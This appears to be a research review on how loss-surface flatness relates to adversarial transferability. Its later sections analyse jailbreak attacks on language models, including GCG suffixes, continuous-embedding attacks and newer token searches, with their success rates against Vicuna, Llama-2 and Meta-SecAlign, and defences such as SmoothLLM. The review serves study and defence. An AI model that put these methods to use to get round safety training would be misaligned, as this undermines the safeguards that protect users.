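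*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines the worst-case and average-case approaches. Its attack, MEF, searches near the adversarial image for the small neighbourhood with the lowest average loss, then raises that average. Qiu and colleagues motivate this with a run of 100 iterations on 100 images, in which successive gradients pointed in quite different directions for the worst-case attacks RAP (average cosine similarity 0.10) and PGN (0.25), but in nearly the same direction for one average-case attack (0.88). They conclude that worst-case attacks jump between weak points, while average-case attacks settle too early. They report that MEF's success rate is 4% higher than PGN's with half the computation.

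### A comparison of nine attacks

Qiu and colleagues directly compare flatness with transfer in a May 2024 version of their work. They ran nine attacks on 100 images, using ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, and tested the resulting examples on other ImageNet networks. All the examples fooled their own surrogate. To measure flatness, they sampled 100 points around each example and computed the loss slope, the average change in loss divided by the distance to the sampled point.

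The table shows seven of the nine attacks. The momentum attacks accumulate gradients over steps, and variance tuning adds information from neighbouring images. Neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS) is the same group's predecessor to MEF.

| Attack | Slope, ResNet-50 | Transfer from ResNet-50 | Slope, Inception-v3 | Transfer from Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.440 | 58.3% | 0.299 | 48.5% |
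| Nesterov momentum | 0.400 | 62.8% | 0.233 | 60.5% |
| Momentum, variance tuning | 0.349 | 79.3% | 0.229 | 71.5% |
| Nesterov, variance tuning | 0.318 | 83.9% | 0.200 | 77.5% |
| RAP | 0.065 | 79.6% | 0.051 | 79.7% |
| PGN | 0.100 | 89.4% | 0.095 | 89.4% |
| NCS | 0.063 | 94.0% | 0.034 | 92.1% |

Across the nine attacks, the rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3, so flatter examples generally transferred better. For a second measure, the standard deviation of the loss among the sampled points, Qiu and colleagues report correlations of −0.92 and −1, but the correlations calculated from their published values are −0.88 and −0.95, which are still strong.

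Individual attacks fit the pattern less well. RAP's slope is lower than PGN's on both surrogates, yet PGN's transfer success rate is about ten percentage points higher. On ResNet-50, variance tuning with Nesterov momentum also transfers better than RAP, although its slope is almost five times as high. RAP used 3,100 gradient computations per image in this comparison and the variance-tuned attack used 200, so a lack of computation can't explain RAP's lower success.

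The neighbourhoods were also very wide. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move by up to 0.5, about eight times the common transfer budget of 16/255. For a 299-by-299 image, such noise has an L2 length of about 150, so a slope of 0.44 means that the loss changes by about 66 on average. But the loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 among the noisy copies, and this hardly differed between attacks on ResNet-50. The reported slope therefore mostly measures the gap between the loss at the adversarial image and a nearly constant loss under heavy noise. The gap can be small because the surroundings have a high loss or because the attack reached a lower peak.

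Attacks that seek flat regions may reach a lower maximum loss. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compared loss surfaces and found that PGN reached flatter regions than plain random sampling, but with a lower maximum loss. They attribute the lower maximum to unstable gradients from random samples, so they guide each sample by the gradient at the previous one. They report that this leads to flat regions with a higher maximum loss and improves transfer.

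The correlation is also across attacks, so it doesn't show whether images in flatter regions transfer better than others from the same attack. Comparing images from the same attack would separate the effect of flatness from other differences between the attacks much more clearly.

### Bounds on the loss of an unseen model

Several groups have tried to turn the intuition into a theorem. Qiu and colleagues bound the difference between the surrogate's and the target's loss on an attacked image. As they state the theorem, its flatness terms describe the neighbourhood of the clean image, which the attacker can't change. The same argument works at the attacked image, where it reduces to

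target loss ≥ surrogate loss − (Rₛ + D + Rₜ).

Rₛ is the average change in the surrogate's loss between the attacked image and its neighbours, and Rₜ is the same average for the target's loss. D is the average difference between the two models' losses on those neighbours.

If the surrogate's loss is 12, with Rₛ = 1, D = 6 and Rₜ = 4, the target's loss is at least 1. Making the surrogate perfectly flat there, with D and Rₜ unchanged, raises this lower bound only to 2. With 1,000 classes, the loss must exceed 6.9 to guarantee a misclassification. Qiu and colleagues say that flattening the surrogate's surface is both necessary and sufficient for better transfer in practice, but this inequality doesn't support either claim. A flat example can fail to transfer if D is large, and a sharp one can transfer if the two models agree on it.

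Zheng and colleagues, who extend the original work on RAP, explicitly include the difference between models in their 2025 bound. The expected attack loss on the targets is at most the measured loss on the surrogates plus a sharpness term and a term for the difference between the surrogate and target distributions. (Their attack loss is low when an attack succeeds, so they look for flat minima while other groups look for flat maxima.) The bound is a reason to choose surrogates with different weaknesses as well as to seek flatness. They tested the two changes separately, and each improved transfer.

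Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, question whether flatness is enough. They bound the average squared difference between the two models' losses on attacked images by the sum of three parts:

- the difference between the models' losses and slopes on clean images
- the squared slope of the surrogate's loss at the attacked image
- the sum of the absolute second derivatives of that loss, one for each pixel value.

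The slope can be small where the second derivatives are large. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with sin(x²). At its peak near x = 1.25, the slope is zero but the second derivative is −6.3. At x = 0.81, the slope is about 1.3 and the second derivative is nearly zero, so the sum of their absolute values is smaller than at the peak, even though the slope is steeper. An attack that minimises only the slope can therefore fail to find the point with the lowest bound.

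This shows that a low slope at one point doesn't guarantee transfer, but flatness could still have an effect. Fan and colleagues' attack penalises the average slope over a neighbourhood of the adversarial image, which also discourages curvature, so Qiu and colleagues would say it seeks flatness. Qiu and colleagues criticise Fan and colleagues for considering only slope and concluding that flatness matters little. But Fan and colleagues' bound includes second derivatives, and they conclude that flatness alone is insufficient.

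The bound also assumes a small change to the image, but changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 on a 299-by-299 image allows an L2 length of about 32. The bound multiplies the squared slope by the square of this length, which is about 1,000. A bound this loose may not rank real adversarial examples correctly.

### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe places where the loss looks flat at close range but changes steeply nearby. They call this deceptive flatness, and suggest it can come from unstable training of the surrogate or from saturation in the loss function. An attack that finds such a place may stop there and overfit to the surrogate.

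Saturation gives a simple example. A targeted attack minimises the loss for a chosen wrong class. This loss is nearly flat once the model is confident in that class, but it rises steeply near and beyond the decision boundary. The flat region that Walter and colleagues found has the same shape if one computes the loss for the predicted label.

According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, RAP can get stuck in a poor region when its search radius or steps are too small, while small gradients close to the image can mislead PGN. They therefore minimise a weighted sum of the largest nearby change in attack loss and the radius times the largest nearby slope. Their attack, which also uses a new sampling method, transferred better than six earlier ones on ImageNet images and on a commercial image-recognition service.

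Within a single neighbourhood, however, the largest slope limits the largest change in loss. If the slope never exceeds 2 within a distance of 0.5, the loss can't change by more than 1. PGN's ideal objective would therefore detect every steep drop inside its radius. The actual attack can miss drops inside the radius because it samples only 20 points in a space of about 268,000 dimensions, and it doesn't sample outside the radius at all. Deceptive flatness therefore results largely from sampling too few points or too small a region, and better sampling could explain part of the improvement.

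### Why seeking flatness helps if ordinary attacks already end in a flat region

Ordinary attacks end at images where the loss has low curvature with respect to the last layer's weights. Most attacks that seek flat regions instead reduce the slope of the loss, or its variation, over nearby images. When a model misclassifies an image with high confidence, the loss can be very flat with respect to those weights but still change steeply over nearby images.

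When a two-class model is confidently wrong, the true label's loss changes with the pixels almost as fast as the gap between the wrong and true logits does. To reach a high loss with a low slope, an attack must therefore find an image where that gap changes slowly with the pixels. Last-layer sharpness doesn't measure how fast the gap changes.

In the previous section's example, the wrong label led by 20 logits and the gap changed by at most 100 per unit of image distance, so the wrong label was guaranteed within a distance of 0.2. If the gap around a second image with the same features changes by at most 20 per unit, κ is the same but the guaranteed distance is 1.0. The second image is therefore more likely to keep the wrong label if the target's decision boundary lies in a slightly different place.

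Flatness in the input and flatness in the weights can change in opposite directions. If a flatness-seeking attack ends at a lower peak in the loss, the model is less certain there. In a two-class model, the confidence factor is 0.095 at a true-label loss of 3, compared with 0.00009 at a loss of 10. If the two images have equal features, the one with a loss of 3 is about 1,000 times as sharp in the last-layer weights, even if its surroundings in the input are flatter.

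The literature sometimes confuses flatness in the model's parameters with flatness in the input. Niu and colleagues define flat maxima as regions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, but their method samples nearby images. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) regularises the trace of a Hessian, and Fan and colleagues include second derivatives, but both measure curvature with respect to the pixels. In the ReLU networks that Fan and colleagues assume, that curvature comes entirely from the softmax, so the confidence factor shrinks it too. An ordinary confident error may therefore already have a small curvature term in their bound but a large slope term.

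Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, measured the surrogate's curvature in the weights during training, not at adversarial images. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, tenfold after 50 passes through the data and again after 100. Adversarial examples transferred best to ten other networks between passes 51 and 55. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue dropped abruptly after each cut, just as transfer peaked. Later, sharpness slowly rose and transfer declined.

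The learning-rate cut could have caused both changes independently, so Gubri and colleagues also trained surrogates to be flat. SAM with an unusually large neighbourhood improved transfer by up to 28.8 percentage points over stopping ordinary training early. This is stronger evidence that training for flat weights helps, though SAM can also change which features a network learns. Combining SAM with RAP improved transfer further, which suggests that a flat surrogate and a flat neighbourhood around the image help in different ways.

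The transfer studies can therefore confirm only a small part of what Walter and colleagues found. The steep slopes around ordinary momentum examples agree with the algebra for the true label's loss at a confident error. But the studies measure finished examples, so they can't show whether sharpness rose and fell during the attack, and they measure slopes over nearby images, which don't establish whether κ is low. A low κ also doesn't predict transfer in general, because examples always transfer between rescaled copies of one network, however much κ differs between the copies. Measuring κ, input slope and transfer on the same images from several attacks would show whether last-layer flatness is related to transfer between separately trained networks.

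## Why attacks on text seldom reach flat regions

The attacks that ended in flat regions all modified images, whose pixel values an attacker can change by tiny amounts. In their 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness during attacks on three language models, where the attacker has to replace whole pieces of text. Sharpness sometimes fell late in these attacks, but it seldom came close to zero.

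A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each prediction is a classification whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. The last layer works as it does in an image classifier, so the formula for κ applies to every predicted token.

Walter and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a jailbreak that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. GCG adds a suffix of tokens to a harmful request, then changes the suffix to make a fixed target phrase that opens a compliant reply more likely. The loss is the average cross-entropy of the tokens in that phrase, so the attack lowers it, whereas the image attacks raised the loss for the true label. κ doesn't depend on the label, so its changes in the two cases are still comparable.

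### Three language models

The models were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, all released in 2023. To save computing time, the group used only the first 100 requests in the benchmark published with GCG. Each attack ran for 100 iterations and tested 1,024 candidate suffixes per iteration.

On Vicuna, mean sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The same pattern was fainter on Guanaco, and attacks on Llama-2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. In one example attack plotted for each model, sharpness clearly rose and then fell. These examples show that this can happen on all three models, but not how common it is.

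Walter and colleagues expect stronger attacks to find flat regions in language models too. But in the October 2025 preprint of their second paper, they focus on images, where attacks are well established and the input space is smooth, and include the language-model curves only in an appendix.

The 2024 paper also suggests using sharpness to detect jailbreaks, because most of the attacked prompts lie in sharp regions. This is the reverse of the proposal for images, which treats unusually low sharpness as a sign of an attack. Detecting jailbreaks this way would work only if ordinary prompts were in flatter regions than attacked ones, and the paper doesn't compare the two.

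### What the raw values show

The normalised curves exaggerate how much the surface flattens. On the raw scale, the axis for mean sharpness runs from about 3,500 to 5,000, so even a curve that fell from the top of the axis to the bottom would drop by only about 30%. The CIFAR-10 curves, by contrast, were plotted on an axis from 0 to 150 and fell almost to zero.

Raw κ values are not comparable between language models and image classifiers, because a larger last layer tends to raise κ, as it did for CIFAR-100. Llama-2-7B's last layer has 131 million weights (32,000 tokens × 4,096 features), compared with 5,120 in a ten-class ResNet-18. The percentage change in κ along a path is a better comparison. All three language models scale their features to a roughly standard size just before the last layer, so most of the change in κ should come from confidence.

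The loss values suggest that confidence stayed moderate. The axis for the mean loss has marks at 0.5 and 1. A loss of 0.5 per token corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If one other token takes the remaining 0.39, the confidence factor is

1 − 0.61² − 0.39² ≈ 0.48,

which is almost the maximum of 0.5 for two classes. If many tokens share the remainder, the factor approaches 0.63. For the factor to fall to 0.002, as it did at the confident error in the earlier two-class example, the target token would need a probability of 0.999, which means a loss of 0.001.

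A mean loss of 0.5 doesn't by itself prove that the surface is sharp, because the losses of a phrase's tokens can differ widely. Suppose nine of ten target tokens have a loss of 0.05 each and the tenth has a loss of 4.55. The mean is still 0.5, but the model is confident about the nine tokens. It can also be confident about the tenth position if it strongly prefers a different token there, such as the start of a refusal. The average confidence factor is then only about 0.09. The high measured sharpness is therefore separate evidence that many predictions remained uncertain.

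Walter and colleagues describe the measurement as "the average relative sharpness per token", but it is unclear whether the average covers only the target phrase or the prompt as well. These models process text from left to right, so changing the suffix can't affect their predictions for the request before it. If the average includes those tokens, their contribution to it could not have fallen, however strong the attack was.

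### Why replacing a token is a coarse step

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector called an embedding. A pixel value can move from 100 to 102, but a typed prompt can't contain a point halfway between two embeddings. An attacker who wants to move a little in some direction has to switch to a token whose embedding lies roughly in that direction, even if that embedding is farther away than intended.

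GCG uses the gradient to choose promising jumps. As Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO-Attack*, it estimates how much the loss would change if a token with embedding e gave way to one with embedding e′:

estimated change = g · (e′ − e),

where g is the gradient of the loss at e. This is a straight-line estimate, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit of distance and the curvature is 10. For a step of 0.1, the estimate is a fall of 0.2 and the actual fall is 0.15. For a jump of 1, the estimate is a fall of 2, but the loss really rises by 3.

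GCG therefore computes the real loss for a sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. Xu and colleagues point out that a long jump in a poor direction can also score better on the estimate than a shorter jump in a good one.

Some tokens have close neighbours, such as the same word with and without a leading space. But *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small fraction of token replacements have a negligible effect on a model's output.

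GCG also changes only one token per iteration, so it can make at most 100 replacements in 100 iterations, while PGD can change all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image in every step. Walter and colleagues' attack evaluated 102,400 candidates per request to choose those replacements, whereas attacking an image took ten gradient steps.

### Discrete inputs and weak search

Text can reach flat regions even though it is discrete, because some real text makes a model assign high probability to the target phrase. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that found such text. The attack lets each position in the suffix hold a weighted mixture of tokens, which can change gradually. After every step, it converts the mixtures back into real tokens and keeps the best real suffix found so far.

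On Vicuna, the mean cross-entropy was between 0.078 and 0.092, depending on the version of the attack. If this is a loss per token, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.92 and a confidence factor of about 0.15, less than a third of the value at a loss of 0.5. Geisler and colleagues define the cross-entropy as a sum over the whole phrase, in which case the individual tokens had even higher probabilities. They didn't measure curvature, but by the formula for κ, the last layer should have been considerably flatter at their suffixes than at a loss of 0.5.

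Discrete inputs make flat regions harder to find but don't rule them out. Geisler and colleagues say that effective prompts made of real tokens appear much harder to find than relaxed ones.

An attacker with full access to a model can optimise the embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2023 overview, describes such attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks on discrete tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested embedding attacks on the same kinds of model that Walter and colleagues used. The table compares their results with those of token searches.

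| Attack | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 54% | Xu and colleagues |
| I-GCG (2025) and TAO-Attack (2026), newer token searches | 100% | 100% | Xu and colleagues |
| Continuous embeddings, optimised for one request | 99.4% to 100% | 100% | Schwinn and colleagues |

GCG fails most often on Llama-2, the model whose path stayed sharp. Llama-2 does not show the same resistance to better token searches or continuous attacks, which supports Walter and colleagues' view that their attack was too weak. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Schwinn and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model complies in any reply during the optimisation. They also don't limit how far the embeddings can move, so their attack has much more freedom than an image attack with a budget of 8/255.

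Other evidence points to weak search. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) found that a random search over tokens, given 1,000 iterations, worked best on the model Gemma-7B with 25-token suffixes. The search did worse with longer suffixes, even though they give an attacker more freedom and should make the target phrase easier to reach. The paper attributes this to a complex loss surface, but it didn't measure the surface's shape.

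A token search can make a model very confident in the target text for one request but fall far short of that confidence for most others. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new token searches and compared them with more than 30 older ones. Three of the older searches reached a loss of 0.01 to 0.03 on a single request, or a probability of at least 0.97 per token. The target was a short, fixed verdict from a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, which was probably easier to make predictable than an ordinary reply. On 40 other requests, the same three searches had an average loss between 0.9 and 1.2.

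None of these studies measured curvature along its attacks, so the evidence for weak search comes only from success rates and losses.

### Safety training

Walter and colleagues point out that their language-model curves resemble those of adversarially trained image networks. They say this is because the language models "have been aligned, i.e., adversarially trained". But ordinary safety training differs from adversarial training. It mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in normal language, which doesn't necessarily prepare it for an optimised suffix.

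Safety training could still contribute, since Llama-2-Chat had the most extensive safety training of the three models and also the sharpest path. But it is unlikely to explain the whole ordering, because Guanaco flattened less than Vicuna even though its developers trained it mainly to hold conversations.

*Claudini* used token searches to try to make models produce ten random tokens, which safety training gives them no particular reason to refuse. The best search reached an average loss of 0.27 per token on Qwen-2.5-7B, but none got below 3.05 on Llama-2-7B, a probability of about 0.05 per token. Something other than refusals therefore makes Llama-2 hard to steer, at least towards random text. The difficulty also depends on the search, because plain GCG reached a lower loss on Llama-2 (4.15) than on Qwen (7.62).

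Even training that is closer to adversarial training doesn't always stop a token search. Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it processes, but the agents' best searches made it produce a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older search after tuning. These results don't show how confident the model was, since the chosen word only had to be the most likely one.

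### Stopping at success

A text attack can succeed while the model is still very uncertain. In many evaluations, the model outputs the most likely token at every step. If each token of a ten-token target phrase has a probability of 0.61, this procedure always produces the phrase, even though random sampling would produce it less than 1% of the time. An attack that stops at this point has crossed the decision boundary but is still on the ridge of high curvature.

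*Mask-GCG* (2025) describes GCG as updating tokens until the attack succeeds. Walter and colleagues plot 100 iterations and don't mention stopping early, so early stopping probably can't explain their curves on its own. Differences in how soon attacks succeed could still explain why the curves differ between models. In Geisler and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 83% of the Vicuna prompts within 60 seconds, or about 18 iterations at 0.3 iterations per second. If Walter and colleagues' attacks were similarly quick, most of those on Vicuna had about 80 iterations left to move beyond the ridge. Many attacks on Llama-2 may never have crossed it.

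Extra iterations also do less for a text attack than for an image attack. An image attack raises the true label's loss, which stays steep even when the model is confidently wrong. GCG lowers the target phrase's loss, which becomes nearly flat as the model grows confident in that phrase. Raising one token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers its loss by only 0.10, while raising another's from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers its loss by 0.69. A search that minimises the average loss therefore gains more from raising the probability of the least likely tokens than from making likely ones almost certain.

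A lower loss also doesn't always produce a more successful jailbreak. Xu and colleagues describe models that begin with the target phrase and then refuse anyway, so getting a model to produce that phrase isn't quite the same as changing an image's label. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of embeddings for many requests at once, the final version was less successful than earlier ones. An attacker who cares only about getting a harmful reply may therefore have no reason to continue optimising into a flat region, even if one exists.

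### Uncertainty natural to language

A CIFAR-10 image has one correct label, but a sentence usually has many reasonable continuations. If ten next tokens are equally plausible, the confidence factor is 0.9, with or without an attack. Ordinary text should therefore have many sharp points, and a text attack may start from much higher sharpness than an image attack.

A strong enough attack can reduce this uncertainty by making each token of a fixed target phrase predictable, as the low losses reported by Geisler and colleagues indicate. Natural uncertainty therefore explains why κ could be high at the start and why it stays high after a moderately successful attack, but not why a stronger attack couldn't reduce it. The model may remain uncertain about tokens outside the target phrase, because the attack doesn't directly optimize for confidence there.

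Attacks on text classifiers could separate the effect of discrete inputs from that of uncertain language, because a film-review classifier, for example, takes tokens as input but has only two possible labels. If a word-replacement attack continued after the label changed and sharpness fell almost to zero, discrete inputs could not be the main obstacle to reaching flat regions. Raina and colleagues, whose work on overconfident classifiers came up earlier, ran such attacks but measured accuracy and confidence, not curvature.

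Vision-language models take images as well as text, so an attacker can change the pixels gradually while the model still replies in words. If sharpness stayed high during a strong attack on the pixels, the cause would more likely be uncertainty in the reply than discrete inputs.

The closest available evidence comes from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which plots the loss of such models as a function of the image. These plots don't measure curvature in the last layer's weights. With cross-entropy, they show large flat regions and many local minima. The attack is stuck in the flat regions at the beginning, when the optimiser struggles to lower the loss, rather than reaching them after it succeeds.

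### How fragile suffixes are

Successful suffixes often stop working after small random changes. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposes a defence based on this weakness, altered characters in suffixes made with GCG. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of the suffix's length reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, as did replacing one continuous stretch of 10%.

This seems very different from adversarial images, many of which keep their wrong label under moderate noise. But changing 10% of the characters may be a large change for a language model. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens of four characters each. Inserting eight characters in different places can break up eight tokens, or 40% of the suffix, and the model may then read the pieces as different tokens. The result for a continuous stretch is stronger evidence, because eight neighbouring characters touch only two or three of the 20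 tokens.

Random damage to a suffix destroys the attack, but some tokens matter less than others. *Mask-GCG* removes tokens that have little influence and reports that the attack stays effective.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that suffixes also differ in how many requests they work on beyond those they were made for. The more widely effective suffixes had a stronger influence on the last tokens the model processes before it replies. This variation makes it plausible that a few attacks end in broad, stable regions even if the average attack doesn't, as the example paths of Walter and colleagues might suggest.

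The fragility of adversarial suffixes fits the idea that most attacks stop close to the decision boundary. If the target tokens have a probability of only 0.61, a small drop can make a refusal the more likely reply. Fragility is only indirect evidence about curvature, though. A suffix with a very low κ could still be fragile, because κ doesn't measure how far the features move when a token changes. Comparing κ at fragile and robust suffixes for the same request would show whether κ and fragility are related, but *SmoothLLM* and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured only attack success and the flow of information through the model.

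### Basins in a language model's weights

Language models can also look flat when all their weights change and the prompts stay fixed. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, then tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. Scores hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin and found that larger models have wider basins.

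Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen's safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, the smallest step they tested ruined every score. The basin is therefore flat in most directions, but performance drops sharply in the worst one.

The basin also depends on how performance is measured. It appears when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but when Chen and colleagues used the likelihood of the answers instead, the surface was smooth and had no flat floor with a sudden edge. Similarly, the rescaled image networks kept the same labels while their confidence and loss changed. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than an effect of right-or-wrong scoring, because the wording of an answer often changes within it while the final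 answer stays correct. But a right-or-wrong score doesn't change with wording or confidence as long as the final answer stays correct, so the basin could still be an effect of the scoring.

Chen and colleagues connect these basins to attacks on prompts through the embedding layer. Replacing a token has the same effect as changing the weights that store its embedding, much as a change to the features is equivalent to a change in the last layer. If a model with random noise in its weights has an average safety score of p, and the replacements change the embeddings by a total length D, the new score is approximately at least

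Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, which keeps the bound above 0.5 only while D is less than about 0.0038. If an attacker replaces 20 tokens, D stays under that limit only if each embedding changes by no more than about 0.0009 on average. Few pairs of tokens are that close, so the bound gives almost no protection against a GCG suffix. Chen and colleagues call the argument heuristic and warn that it doesn't cover changes that alter how the text splits into tokens. The bound also applies to the model with noise added to its weights, not to the original model.

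They then tried to widen the basin by adding noise to a small GPT-2 model's weights during training. The resulting model tolerated more noise and forgot less when later trained on other data. This suggests that broad basins help a model keep what it has learned, which is different from helping it resist a hostile prompt.

The basins are compatible with the sharp paths that Walter and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues changed all the weights at once and scored final answers over whole sets of prompts, while κ measures the curvature of the loss in the last layer for individual token predictions. A model can keep giving the same answers when random noise is added to its weights, even if many of those predictions are uncertain and therefore sharp.
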